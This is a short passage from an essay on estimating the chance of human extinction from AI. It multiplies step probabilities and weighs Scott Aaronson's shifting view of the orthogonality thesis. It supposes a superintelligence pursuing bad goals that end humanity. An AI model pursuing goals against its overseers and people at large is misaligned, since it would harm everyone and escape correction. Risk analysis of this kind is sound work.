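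A low estimate of the chance of extinction now depends more on Aaronson's doubt about orthogonality. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a 0.3 chance of bad goals gave a 17 percent chance of extinction. If the events of 2026 convince someone that companies will certainly build a superintelligence and that it will certainly pursue goals, the 0.8 probability for each of those steps becomes 1. The product then rises to 27 percent, even if their opinion of the superintelligence's values hasn't changed. To stay at 2 percent, they would have to cut the chance of bad goals to about 2.2 percent. Aaronson has moved the other way, from rejecting the practical form of the thesis to being unsure about it.
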